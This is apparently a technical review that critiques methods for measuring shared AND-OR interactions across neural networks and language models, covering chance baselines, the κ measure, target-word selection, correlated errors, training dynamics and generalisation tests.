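Statisticians have studied the same row penalty in regression, where the aim is to find which variables have nonzero weights. *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions* (Negahban and Wainwright, 2009) compared estimating two regressions jointly with fitting a separate lasso to each. For random, normally distributed data, the joint method needed about $(4-3q)/2$ times as many observations as the separate fits, where $q$ is the fraction of relevant variables that the two regressions share. It needed half as many when they shared all of these variables, twice as many when they shared none, and fewer only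 when they shared more than two thirds.

That threshold doesn't carry over to interactions, because extraction uses every masked output instead of a random sample. But the warning is relevant, because the penalty is useful when the overlap is real but can do harm otherwise. High overlap under joint extraction therefore can't by itself justify the method's assumption.

### Controls that would separate the two explanations

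Several tests would help measure how much overlap the objective produces:

| Test | What it would show | Did Chen and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract jointly from a trained network and an unrelated or untrained one | Overlap without a common task | No |
| Shuffle one network's variables, then extract jointly | Overlap between networks with mismatched words but the same typical group sizes | No |
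| Check shared interactions in a third network left out of the extraction | Whether they extend beyond the networks that the search aligned | No |
| Extract AND interactions only | Overlap without a free choice of split | Yes, as a competing method |
| Vary $\alpha$ | How the overlap responds to the strength of the reward | Yes |

Untrained networks are the simplest control, but they could give unusually low overlap because their outputs may barely change when words are hidden and their interactions may not be sparse. A network trained for another task on the same sentences, such as identifying the topic of a review, would be a closer match. Any overlap between it and a sentiment classifier would have to come from the language the tasks share, general tendencies of the networks, or the extraction method.

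Shuffling takes less computation because it needs no new model calls, and it would also help with the small classifiers. Here it has to happen before the joint search, so that the search can try to align the shuffled network's interactions with the other network's. Researchers could relabel the words in one network's stored outputs, so that the output with only "cold" visible becomes the output with only "wet" visible, and run the search again. If the real pair shared 50 percent of its interactions and the shuffled pair shared 40 percent, most of the overlap would not depend on which words mattered. The case for common structure would be much stronger if the shuffled pair shared only 10 percent.

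Researchers could use a third network, C, to test whether joint extraction from A and B finds interactions that generalise beyond those two networks. They would extract interactions separately from C and count how many of the interactions shared by A and B are also salient in C. They should compare this count with the count for an equal number of interactions, with the same orders, extracted from A alone, because arbitrary choices in C's explanation would lower both counts. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how well a network's interactions generalise, similarly trains a separate baseline network on the test data and measures what proportion of the original network's interactions transfer to it.

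The AND-only test is the only control in which the method cannot create agreement. Chen and colleagues found that joint extraction gave sparser interactions and higher overlap than AND-only extraction on the BERT models. They present this as an advantage of their method, but the comparison doesn't show what caused the extra overlap. OR terms can describe redundant words with fewer large groups, the error terms can absorb small differences between the networks, and the objective rewards agreement, all of which would raise the overlap. Running the same joint search on shuffled outputs would help separate the effect of rewarding agreement from the other two.

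These tests are practical because Zhang's group, the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, lists public code for the joint method. Repeating the extraction on all 200 film reviews would also take only about two and a half hours, at 45 seconds per sentence.

### Does a task have a set of "ultimate interactions"?

Chen and colleagues infer from the similarity between ResNet-20 and VGG-16 that there "probably existed a set of ultimate interactions for a task", and that well-optimised networks are likely to converge to it. The similarity is interesting because the two architectures are quite different, but the evidence for this general claim comes mainly from two networks on one easy task, distinguishing the digit 3 from other digits.

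It is also unclear what the ultimate set would contain. An interaction is defined for a particular input, choice of variables and baseline, and even one network can have several equally sparse explanations. A set of AND and OR interactions could therefore be unique only under a rule for choosing among those explanations. AND-only interactions avoid this ambiguity. For them, the claim would mean that well-trained networks converge to the same outputs on masked inputs, which researchers can test directly without a joint search.

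The phrase "well-optimised" makes the claim harder to refute, because if two networks disagree, a defender can always say that one needed more training or was too small, as Chen and colleagues suggest for BERT. A fair test would need a measure of optimisation chosen in advance, such as loss on new data, and a prediction of how the overlap should change with it.

If an ultimate set exists, the set of interactions shared by all the networks should shrink at first as good networks are added, for example from two to five to ten, and then level off well above chance. Joint extraction would make this test too easy to pass, because its reward for sharing interactions grows with the number of networks. An effect of 1 for the same group in ten networks has a row penalty of 1, while ten effects of 1 for ten different groups have a penalty of 10. The shuffled control would therefore have to include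 as many networks as the test.

Later work hasn't adopted the joint set as a standard. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) cites the joint method but extracts interactions with the single-network objective. Lou and colleagues also extract interactions from each language model separately, so their objective doesn't reward overlap between models.

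## Overlap between large language models

Lou and colleagues compared 16 open-weight language models. Pairs of models shared up to 22 interactions when predicting the same word, several times more than uniform chance would produce, but most of each model's salient interactions had no counterpart in the other model. The study's best-known figure, a shared portion of 61 to 77 percent among the more advanced models, makes the overlap look larger because it is calculated from net effects, after positive and negative effects have cancelled.

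### An earlier study of one model

Zhang's group first applied the method to a language model in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which studied OPT-1.3B using sentences the model had generated. One sentence mentions force and acceleration and stops after "as described by Newton's laws of". The strongest effects on the next word, "motion", came from "laws" (5.99), "Newton's" (3.73) and the two together (1.10).

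They also checked whether similar sentences have similar interactions. An example is "Diabetes is a disease that affects the body's ability to use" and a paraphrase that replaces "disease that affects" with "condition that impairs". On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for the sizes of the effects, the similarity averaged 0.57 for the 5 strongest interactions in each sentence and 0.42 for the 30 strongest.

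These results concern one model's consistency across sentences. For consistency between networks, Shen and colleagues relied on Li and Zhang's earlier work with small classifiers. Chen and colleagues later compared LLaMA with OPT-1.3B and Aquila-7B, and Lou and colleagues extended the comparison to many more models.

### How Lou and colleagues compared the models

| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen-7B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-8B |
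| LLaMA | LLaMA-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B |
| Other models that continue text | Falcon-7B, GLM-Z1-9B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B |
| Models trained to fill in hidden words | BERT-large, RoBERTa-large |

The numbers in most names give the model's size in billions of parameters. Even the models that Lou and colleagues call advanced are fairly small. The researchers left out larger models and closed ones because of the computation required.

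The researchers used 40 sentence beginnings as prompts, 20 from a collection of financial texts and 20 from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each prompt, they chose ten words at random as the variables, excluding articles, prepositions and conjunctions. They then used each model's outputs on the 1,024 masked versions to find its sparsest AND-OR split.

To compare two models, the researchers needed a single next token (roughly, a word) to explain. They ranked all possible next tokens by score in each model, added each token's two ranks, and chose the token with the lowest sum. An interaction counted as shared only if it had the same type (AND or OR) and sign in both models. For example, in a prompt where the target was "rules", the words "fly" and "airspace" had an OR effect of −0.53 in one model. A second model would share this interaction only if it also had a salient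 negative OR effect for those two words.

Sixteen models make 120 possible pairs. Lou and colleagues tested selected pairs, some within a family and some across families.

### How many interactions the models share

Each prediction had between 2 and 22 shared interactions and between 58 and 78 unshared ones. The extremes pair up to 80 (2 + 78 and 22 + 58), so the study probably kept 80 interactions per model, which would put the overlap between 2.5 and 27.5 percent. The shared interactions were stronger on average and tended to involve fewer words.

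Ten words form 1,023 groups, each with a possible AND and OR effect, so there are 2,046 candidate interactions. Two random sets of 80 would have $80\times80/2046\approx3.1$ interactions in common on average. If signs were also random, about 1.6 would match in sign. The counts range from 2, barely above this level, to 22, about 14 times as high.

As with the small classifiers, this calculation underestimates chance overlap if both models favour small groups. Suppose that half of each model's 80 interactions involve one or two words. There are only 110 candidates of that size, so the expected overlap is

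$$\frac{40\times40}{110}+\frac{40\times40}{1936}\approx14.5+0.8=15.4,$$

or 7.7 after requiring the same sign. It rises to about 10 if 80 percent of the small groups' effects are positive in each model, because the signs then match more often. These proportions are invented, but they show that the middle of the reported range could be close to chance. The top would still be about twice the chance level.

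Single words can make the count of shared interactions too low or too high, because their AND and OR labels are interchangeable. A word that matters to both models is not counted as shared if it is labeled AND in one and OR in the other. If the search splits a word's effect between the two labels, one important word can count as two shared interactions.

Lou and colleagues do not report how much overlap to expect by chance or how well repeated extractions from the same model agree. The lack of a repeat-extraction comparison matters more for interpreting the unshared interactions, because Chen and colleagues found little agreement between repeated extractions from one BERT model. It is therefore unclear how many of the 58 to 78 unshared interactions reflect real differences between the models.

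A random-weight control would also help. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) includes one in its comparison of how models distribute attention among the words of a text. Almost no similarity remained when one model's parameters were randomised or its layers were shuffled, even between models with identical architectures, so the similarity in attention depends on training. The overlap in interactions probably does too, but no comparable test exists for the language models in Lou and colleagues' study.

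### Cancellation and the measure κ

Interactions can push the score of the target word up or down. To measure how much these effects cancel, Lou and colleagues divide the size of their sum by the sum of their sizes:

$$\rho=\frac{\left|\sum_S I(S)\right|}{\sum_S |I(S)|}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is 1 when all effects have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. It was consistently higher for shared interactions than for unshared ones. Lou and colleagues conclude that unshared interactions behave like noise specific to one model.

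Noise would produce this pattern. The effects of all the groups add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the fully visible and fully masked inputs, so a fluctuation on a partly masked input can't change their total. For example, if a model's score with only the first of two words visible rises by 0.3, the first word's effect rises by 0.3 and the pair's effect falls by 0.3. Once a study discards the weaker interactions, these changes cancel only approximately.

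However, the noise may not come from anything the model learned. It could also come from the choice of AND-OR split, because changing the split on a partly masked input adds effects that sum to zero, both among the AND interactions and among the OR interactions. An unfinished search for the split could therefore leave many interactions that cancel each other and don't match another model's. Repeating the extraction on one model would show how much of the cancellation arises this way.

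$\rho$ also depends on the size of the set. If effects are equally strong and have random signs, $\rho$ averages about 0.25 for a set of 10 interactions and 0.1 for a set of 70. Shared sets are much smaller than unshared ones, so some of the difference in $\rho$ would appear even if the two kinds of interaction were otherwise alike.

The measure κ is the shared interactions' portion of the net effects:

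$$\kappa=\frac{|\text{net shared effect}|}{|\text{net shared effect}|+|\text{net unshared effect}|}.$$

Lou and colleagues calculate κ for each model, average it over the prompts, and take the mean of the two results. If a prompt's shared effects are all positive and sum to 4, while its positive unshared effects sum to 10 and its negative ones to −8.5, the net unshared effect is 1.5 and κ is $4/5.5$, or 73 percent. But the shared interactions account for only 18 percent of the total absolute effect, which is $4+10+8.5=22.5$.

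The table keeps the shared effects at +4 and changes only the negative unshared effects.

| Unshared effects | Net unshared effect | κ | Shared part of total absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −5 | +5 | 44% | 21% |
| +10 and −8.5 | +1.5 | 73% | 18% |
| +10 and −10 | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| +10 and −13 | −3 | 57% | 15% |

κ more than doubles between the first and third rows, although the shared interactions stay the same and their part of the total effect falls. Two pairs of models can therefore have very different values of κ because the unshared effects cancel to different degrees.

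κ also needs a baseline of its own. Suppose that 20 of a model's 80 interactions are shared and that all the signs are random. If the effects are equally strong, κ averages about 40 percent. If the shared effects are three times as strong as the others, it averages about 60 percent, although nothing makes the shared interactions push in a consistent direction. For real models, researchers could calculate κ for random sets of interactions with the same sizes and strengths as the shared ones, and see how far the observed value exceeds the result.

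The net effect is still worth knowing. If hundreds of small effects cancel, the model's final score may depend mainly on a few others, and it would be interesting if many models shared them. κ would be easier to interpret alongside the shared part of the total absolute effect.

### Do more capable models share more?

On the financial texts, κ ranged from 60.99 to 77.46 percent among the more advanced models, which include Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. It was lower for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. The pattern was similar on WikiText. Lou and colleagues summarise the result as more than two thirds of the prediction score coming from shared interactions, but their lowest value for the advanced models, 60.99 percent, is below two thirds. "Prediction score" is also imprecise, because κ compares the sizes of two net effects that may have opposite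 signs.

BERT and RoBERTa are poor examples of weak models in this comparison because they were trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, not to predict the next word from a prefix. Their low similarity to the other models may come more from this difference in training than from lower capability. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a better test because it belongs to the same family and generation as Qwen2.5-14B but is much smaller. It also had lower similarity on WikiText, which is some evidence that size or capability matters.

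Twenty prompts per dataset leave a lot of uncertainty in the average κ. Lou and colleagues note that shared interactions dominate on some prompts and unshared ones on others. If κ varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over 20 prompts would have a margin of error of about ±11 points. The advanced models span a range of 16 points, so the ranking of individual pairs may not be reliable. A gap between advanced and weak models that appears in many pairs and both datasets is more credible.

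### The choice of target word

Explaining the same word in both models avoids comparing two different predictions. But choosing a word that both models rank highly can raise the overlap, and may raise it more for pairs of capable models.

Two capable models will often rank the same word first, giving a rank sum of 2. Weaker models may disagree on the top word. If one word ranks first in model A but thirtieth in model B, and another ranks fourth in A and fifth in B, the rule picks the second word, which neither model ranks first. The study would then compare confident predictions for the capable pair with less confident ones for the weaker pair.

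A model's confidence in the target word directly affects its interactions. Suppose two models each give the word a probability of 0.9 on the full prompt and 0.001 with the ten words hidden. The log-odds rise from −6.9 to 2.2, so each model's interactions must sum to about +9.1. Positive effects then far outweigh negative ones in both models, which makes matching signs more likely. If the probability on the full prompt were 0.01 instead, the interactions would sum to only +2.3.

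Models also agree more in general on predictable words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their random seed. By the end of training, the models agreed strongly on very predictable words and considerably less on all others. A rule that selects words to which both models assign high probability will tend to select these very predictable words.

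The simplest control would use the same target word for every pair of models, such as the actual next word in the text. Researchers could then compare capable and weaker pairs on prompts where all the models give that word a similar probability. If the capable pairs still shared more interactions, the choice of target could not explain the difference.

### Similar errors in capable models

Studying the mistakes language models make helps distinguish similarity from capability. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of similarity, because their skill at the task doesn't explain it.

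*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong answers each, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

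They then used a regression to estimate how company, accuracy and, where known, architecture relate to this agreement. In the larger set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more. In the smaller set, accuracy was associated with a much larger increase, about 13.5 points, compared with 2.2 for being from the same company. The greater agreement among capable models therefore doesn't seem to come only from comparing models from the same company.

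In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to every answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, which reduces the influence of models that descend from one another. The similarity of mistakes increased with accuracy on both question sets. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

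Both studies estimate chance agreement by assuming that models choose evenly among the wrong answers. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which raises agreement among any reasonable test-takers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this. For each pair of its 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how tempting the answers to each question are. Even after this correction, the average pair failed together more often than chance predicts. Matching interactions by order serves the same purpose, since both methods account for choices that are popular with almost any model.

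They also measured how similarly two models write by testing whether a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. Pairs whose texts had fewer patterns in common made fewer of the same mistakes on separate tests, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, so similar mistakes seem to depend on more than capability. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22, but its direction was the same on all ten benchmarks.

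Forecasting errors are highly correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because any sensible forecaster will be wrong about a surprising event. The higher correlation between models suggests that they have more in common than these unavoidable errors, although the comparison is rough because the human figures come from another study.

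None of these studies measured interactions, and two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. For a stricter test of the interaction results, researchers could collect prompts on which two models confidently predict the same wrong word and compare their interactions there. If the models still shared many interactions, the correct rule for the task could not be the reason. Common data, lineage or a general habit, such as repeating names, would be a more likely explanation. In an example from Shen and colleagues, OPT-1.3B completes "Physicist Isaac Newton was born in the village of" with "Newton", and the word "Newton" in the prompt has by far the strongest effect, at 6.26.

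### Common training data and lineage

The high κ that Lou and colleagues found between families such as Qwen, Gemma and GLM might come from shared training data, since lineage alone probably doesn't explain it. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers of large models often train on overlapping web text, and predicts that this overlap makes the models' internal representations more alike. It also cites earlier work in which models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, such as face images, ended up similar. Two models may therefore resemble each other because they were trained on the same documents, or because any large sample of English contains the same regularities.

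Shared training data can also explain the link between capability and similarity. As Fehlauer and colleagues note, language models that fitted the same data perfectly would make identical predictions. They compared models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with five random seeds for each size. All the models had the same training data, and those of the same size had the same architecture. The larger models became more alike late in training, while the smallest finished about as different as they had started. So greater capacity can make models more similar even when they don't share more data. But the models would also converge on accidental patterns in their shared dataset, so the result doesn't show that they learned only what the language requires.

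Some of the compared models are related more directly. For example, the DeepSeek model is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on 800,000 examples for two to three passes, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-8B was also trained on text from larger Qwen3 models, then trained to match the next-word scores of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This would encourage it to have the same interactions as its teachers, because the method for measuring interactions uses next-word probabilities. But neither teacher was in Lou and colleagues' comparison, and having a Qwen teacher doesn't by itself explain why Qwen3-8B resembles LLaMA3-8B.

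Undisclosed connections between companies are harder to rule out. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) concludes that most well-known models show signs of heavy training on other models' outputs, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. However, one of its two measures is the similarity of the models' responses, which could also result from shared data.

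Family relationships between models can be detected from their outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, used output similarity to build a family tree of 111 open and 45 closed models that matched the known relationships well. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between related and unrelated models when the models estimated unknown quantities. Across 105 pairs, the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values were given less weight. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause of this correlation. Shared lineage can evidently make models more similar, but models with no known family connection can also be very similar.

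Later stages of training could also make models more alike, because developers often train them to answer in similar ways. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different leading models often give very similar answers even to open-ended questions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) investigated where this similarity begins by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about a thousand examples. These included 30 metaphors that showed the format but avoided the five test topics. The model still tended to repeat a particular comparison for most of these topics, such as time as a river. Adding one example of that comparison raised its frequency to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. One example comparing time to a sandwich had almost no effect, but the model could learn an unlikely comparison from five to seven copies.

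Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences from the first stage of training and doesn't usually create them. If the same is true of interactions, similar fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused most of the overlap. But the 800,000 examples used to fine-tune the DeepSeek model are a much stronger intervention than a few metaphors, and could well have introduced new patterns.

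Researchers could measure this effect with existing models. *DeepSeek-R1* lists versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B that were trained on the same 800,000 examples. Researchers could extract interactions from the two original models and the two DeepSeek versions, using the same prompts and target words for all four. If the DeepSeek versions shared more interactions with each other than the originals did, learning from a common teacher would be a likely cause. Any overlap between the originals would need another explanation.

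## How shared and unshared interactions arise during training

Extracting interactions before and during training can show when networks' common interactions appeared, which comparing only the finished networks can't. Untrained networks also have interactions, but few match those of a trained network, so training seems to create most of the shared interactions. It is harder to establish whether the shared interactions are also the ones that generalize to new data.

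### Interactions before training

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extracted interactions from networks with random starting weights and again as training went on. They tested image classifiers, the language model BERT and a network for three-dimensional point clouds on a total of six datasets. An interaction counted as salient if its effect was at least 3 percent of the average gap between the network's outputs for fully visible and fully masked inputs. This threshold shrinks with the gap, so even very weak effects can be salient in an untrained network.

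Before training, medium-order interactions had most of the total strength, and interactions among very few or very many input variables had little. The plot of strength by order was therefore shaped like a spindle.

The number of possible groups at each order can be enough to produce this shape. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* proves that if every group's effect is random noise of the same typical size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of groups of that order. Ten variables form 252 groups of five but only 10 groups of one. If the noise is in the masked outputs instead, larger groups have noisier effects and the peak moves from order 5 to order 6. The table gives each order's share of the total strength in both cases, for ten variables and AND terms only.

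| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise in every interaction | 1% | 4% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 1% | <1% |
| Equal noise in every masked output | <1% | 1% | 5% | 12% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 3% | <1% |

The extraction method finds mostly small groups of inputs in trained networks but not in untrained ones. This is evidence against the claim that extraction alone produces the patterns seen in trained networks, because a method that always favoured small groups would find mostly small groups in both.

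The results still depend somewhat on the extraction method. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, extracted only AND interactions from trained networks and found more salient groups of medium order than of low order. Part of the difference may come from counting groups instead of adding up their strengths, since many weak five-variable groups can outnumber ten strong single variables. Leaving out OR terms may also matter, because describing redundant inputs with AND terms alone requires additional large groups. Estimates of chance overlap therefore need to use counts for each order from the same extraction method as the comparison between networks.

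*Technical Report* directly compared untrained networks with trained ones and found that most of the untrained networks' interactions had no match in the trained ones. This is evidence that masking and extraction don't make just any two networks share most of their interactions.

But the mismatch in orders would keep the overlap low anyway. In the earlier ten-variable illustration, two networks whose salient groups were mostly small shared 41 percent of them by chance. If one network's salient groups were spread evenly over all possible groups, the expected overlap would be 4 percent. Overlap could therefore rise tenfold during training just because both networks' salient groups became mostly small. Comparing two untrained networks would better test for agreement that comes from the architecture or the masking, because both would have the same spindle-shaped distribution.

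### The two phases of training

In the first phase, the medium- and high-order interactions left over from the random weights fade and low-order ones grow. In the second, the network adds interactions of steadily higher order. Ren and colleagues found this sequence in every type of network they tested.

The second phase begins at about the time the network starts to overfit, meaning that its loss (a measure of prediction error) falls faster on training data than on test data. This is partly true by definition, because *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* defines the boundary between the phases as the point where the gap between the two losses starts to widen. The timing is therefore less informative than the finding that most networks had only interactions of the lowest orders just before this point.

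Ren and colleagues explain the second phase by treating training as a gradual reduction of noise. Suppose the finished network has a single interaction of order $k$ with effect $w^*$. The interaction is active on only one in $2^k$ masked inputs, and Ren and colleagues assume that its noise variance is $2^k\sigma^2$. The effect that minimises the expected squared error is then

$$\hat w=\frac{w^*}{1+4^k\sigma^2}.$$

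The effects of large groups of variables appear last as $\sigma^2$ falls. At $\sigma^2=0.01$, the network has 96 percent of the final effect for a single variable, 61 percent for a group of three and 9 percent for a group of five. At $\sigma^2=0.0001$, it has at least 90 percent in each case.

With all interactions present, this model closely matched the measured strengths at each order. But Ren and colleagues chose the noise level that fitted best at each point in training, and they took the target effects from the finished network. The model therefore describes how a network approaches its own final interactions, including overfitted ones, and two networks could follow the same course but end with different sets of interactions. The model also isn't independent evidence of sharing, because Ren and colleagues justify the fixed set of targets by citing earlier findings that networks trained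 for the same task have similar interactions.

Interactions that appear early aren't necessarily correct. Zhou and colleagues trained a five-layer network on functions that each had exactly one AND interaction among ten variables. When the interaction was small, the network learned it directly. When it was large, the network first learned a mixture of smaller interactions and only later removed them.

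Two networks could easily share these temporary substitutes. For example, if all masked inputs count equally, the best approximation to $x_1x_2x_3$ that uses only single variables gives each variable an effect of 0.25. Two networks at this stage would share three interactions that are not in the true function. Sharing early in training can therefore mean that both networks simplify the task in the same way before learning it.

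### The reference-network test

*Technical Report* proposes a way to test whether each interaction generalises to new data:

1. Train the network of interest on the training set, and a second network, the reference, on the test set.
2. Give both networks the same input and extract their interactions.
3. Count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign.

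The third step applies the definition of a shared interaction and adds the sign requirement. "Generalisable" therefore means "shared with a network trained on other examples", so the test can't independently confirm that shared interactions generalise. It is still stricter than changing only the random seed, because the networks can't match by memorising the same examples. But both can learn an accidental pattern, such as the birds' blue backgrounds, if it appears in both the training set and the test set.

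The experiments are in the first version of *Technical Report*, while a later version keeps mainly the method. They cover two VGG and two ResNet networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, and a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species. The experiments on film reviews use two BERT models, Qwen3-1.7B and a fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B. According to the conclusion, the study tested no model above one billion parameters, but the Qwen and Llama models are both larger than that, so their results need more caution. A target and a reference fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would also share whatever that model had learned before fine-tuning.

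The main measure is the strength of the matched interactions divided by the strength of all salient interactions. Most networks went through three phases:

| Stage | Interactions | Match with the reference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Mostly medium-order noise | Few match | |
| Phase 1 | Noise disappears and low-order interactions grow | Matched share rises | Gap between training and test loss stays small |
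| Phase 2 | New interactions have increasingly high order | New ones match less and less often | Both losses fall, but test loss more slowly |
| Phase 3 | Almost all new interactions have high order | Very few new ones match | Training loss falls, test loss stays flat or rises |

The third phase comes from splitting the earlier account's second phase at the point where further training stops improving results on test data. During phase 2, the matched share can fall while the network keeps learning useful interactions. For example, if matched strength grows from 6 out of a total of 10 to 7 out of 14, the share drops from 60 to 50 percent even though the network has gained a matched interaction.

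Using only one reference can also underestimate generalisation, because the reference may not have learned every useful pattern in its data. *Technical Report* therefore varied the number of references and counted an interaction as generalisable if it matched any of them. Adding a reference can only add matches, not remove them. If matches are independent, a meaningless interaction with a 5 percent chance of matching one reference has a 23 percent chance of matching at least one of five, and a 40 percent chance of matching at least one of ten.

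*Technical Report* acknowledges that no clear boundary separates generalisable from non-generalisable interactions. Recording how many references each interaction matches would make such a boundary unnecessary. An interaction found in nine out of ten references is much better supported than one found in only one, but the "any" rule treats them the same.

### How sharing changes with order

High-order interactions matched the reference less than low-order ones did in most of the networks in *Technical Report*. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) ran a similar test by training a separate VGG-16 on each half of the Tiny-ImageNet training set. After 256 passes through the data, more than 70 percent of the first network's single-patch effects, measured by strength, matched those in the second network. The figure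 was 32.75 percent for groups of six patches. Across all orders, 42.7 percent of positive effects and 31.6 percent of negative effects matched.

After only eight passes, most of the strength was in groups of one or two patches, and these already matched well. This fits the account that networks first learn simple interactions they share. Zhang and colleagues also found the most sharing at orders 1 and 2 in two pairs of language models, including Qwen2.5-7B paired with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

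Allowing for chance changes how we should interpret the decline, because there are only ten single patches. Suppose eight are salient in the second network and 80 percent of single-patch effects are positive in each network. Two effects matched at random would then have the same sign 68 percent of the time, so the overlap expected by chance would be $0.8\times0.68$, or 54 percent. The observed overlap, just over 70 percent, is only moderately higher.

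Six patches can be chosen in 210 ways, so there are 420 possible AND and OR interactions. If 20 of them were salient in the second network, random matching would give an overlap of under 5 percent even if the signs always agreed. The 32.75 percent overlap that Zhang and colleagues present as a sign of weak generalisation could therefore be better evidence of common structure than the overlap of over 70 percent for single patches.

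This calculation assumes that all groups of six are equally likely, so it probably underestimates the overlap expected by chance. Suppose three patches show the main object, and both networks' salient groups of six always include them. That leaves only 70 possible interactions, and the expected overlap before checking signs rises to 29 percent. The networks could overlap this much because the same patches matter in both, even if the patches combine differently. Matching interactions by order alone doesn't account for this, so a stricter control would also preserve how often each patch appears in the salient groups.

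### Removing unshared interactions

*Technical Report* tests more directly whether unshared interactions cause overfitting by subtracting their effects from the network's output, converting the result back into a probability and recalculating the loss. The training loss rose, the test loss barely changed, and the gap between them shrank considerably.

For example, suppose the log-odds of the correct answer are 5 on a training input and 1 on a test input. The losses are 0.007 and 0.313, a gap of 0.306. If the unshared effects add up to +3 on the training input and cancel on the test input, removing them lowers the training log-odds to 2. The training loss rises to 0.127 and the gap falls to 0.186, although the network does no better on the test input.

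*Technical Report* concludes that the removed interactions were the fundamental cause of overfitting. The result does suggest that they help more on training examples than on new ones, but the comparison isn't symmetrical because the reference network was trained on the test inputs with their correct labels, but not on the training inputs. On a test input, its interactions therefore tend to push strongly towards the correct answer. Interactions in the first network that push away from that answer are less likely to match in sign, so the procedure tends to remove them. The calculation therefore uses information about the test labels, which could hide a loss of useful interactions.

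Training the reference on a third set of examples would solve this problem, because both the training and the test inputs would be new to it. As a control, researchers should also remove random interactions with the same orders, signs and strengths as the unshared ones. If the gap shrank just as much, the order and strength of the removed interactions would explain the result, not whether another network shared them.

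A smaller gap between training and test performance also doesn't guarantee better predictions. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that researchers had steered towards low-, middle- or high-order interactions. The low-order networks had the smallest gap but fitted the training data less well, and final test accuracy was similar for all the networks.

### Other measures of generalisation

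Zhou and colleagues used an older measure that needs only one network. For each category and order, they averaged each group's effect over the training samples and, separately, over the test samples. They then compared the two sets of averages using the score $J$ from the small-network comparisons, keeping positive and negative effects separate. Low-order interactions were more similar between training and test samples than high-order ones, on both tabular data and handwritten digits.

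The older measure checks whether the same network uses an interaction again on new inputs, while the reference-network test checks whether a different network uses it on the same input. If a network reacts oddly to masked patches, it can do so on both training and test images, and the older measure will count this as generalisation. Comparing the network with a reference network would reveal the mistake, unless the reference network reacted in the same way.

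The older measure also requires a group to mean the same thing in different inputs. That works for the columns of a table, but "the third and seventh words" has no consistent meaning across sentences. *Technical Report* says it uses a reference network instead because searching for the same words in many test sentences would take a lot of computation.

In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two kinds of interaction using only the distribution of strength over orders. They propose that generalisable interactions have a decay-shaped distribution, weaker at each higher order, while non-generalisable interactions have a spindle-shaped one. They fit a mixture of the two shapes to each network, using the noise model described above for the decay and an adjustable version of the group count for the spindle.

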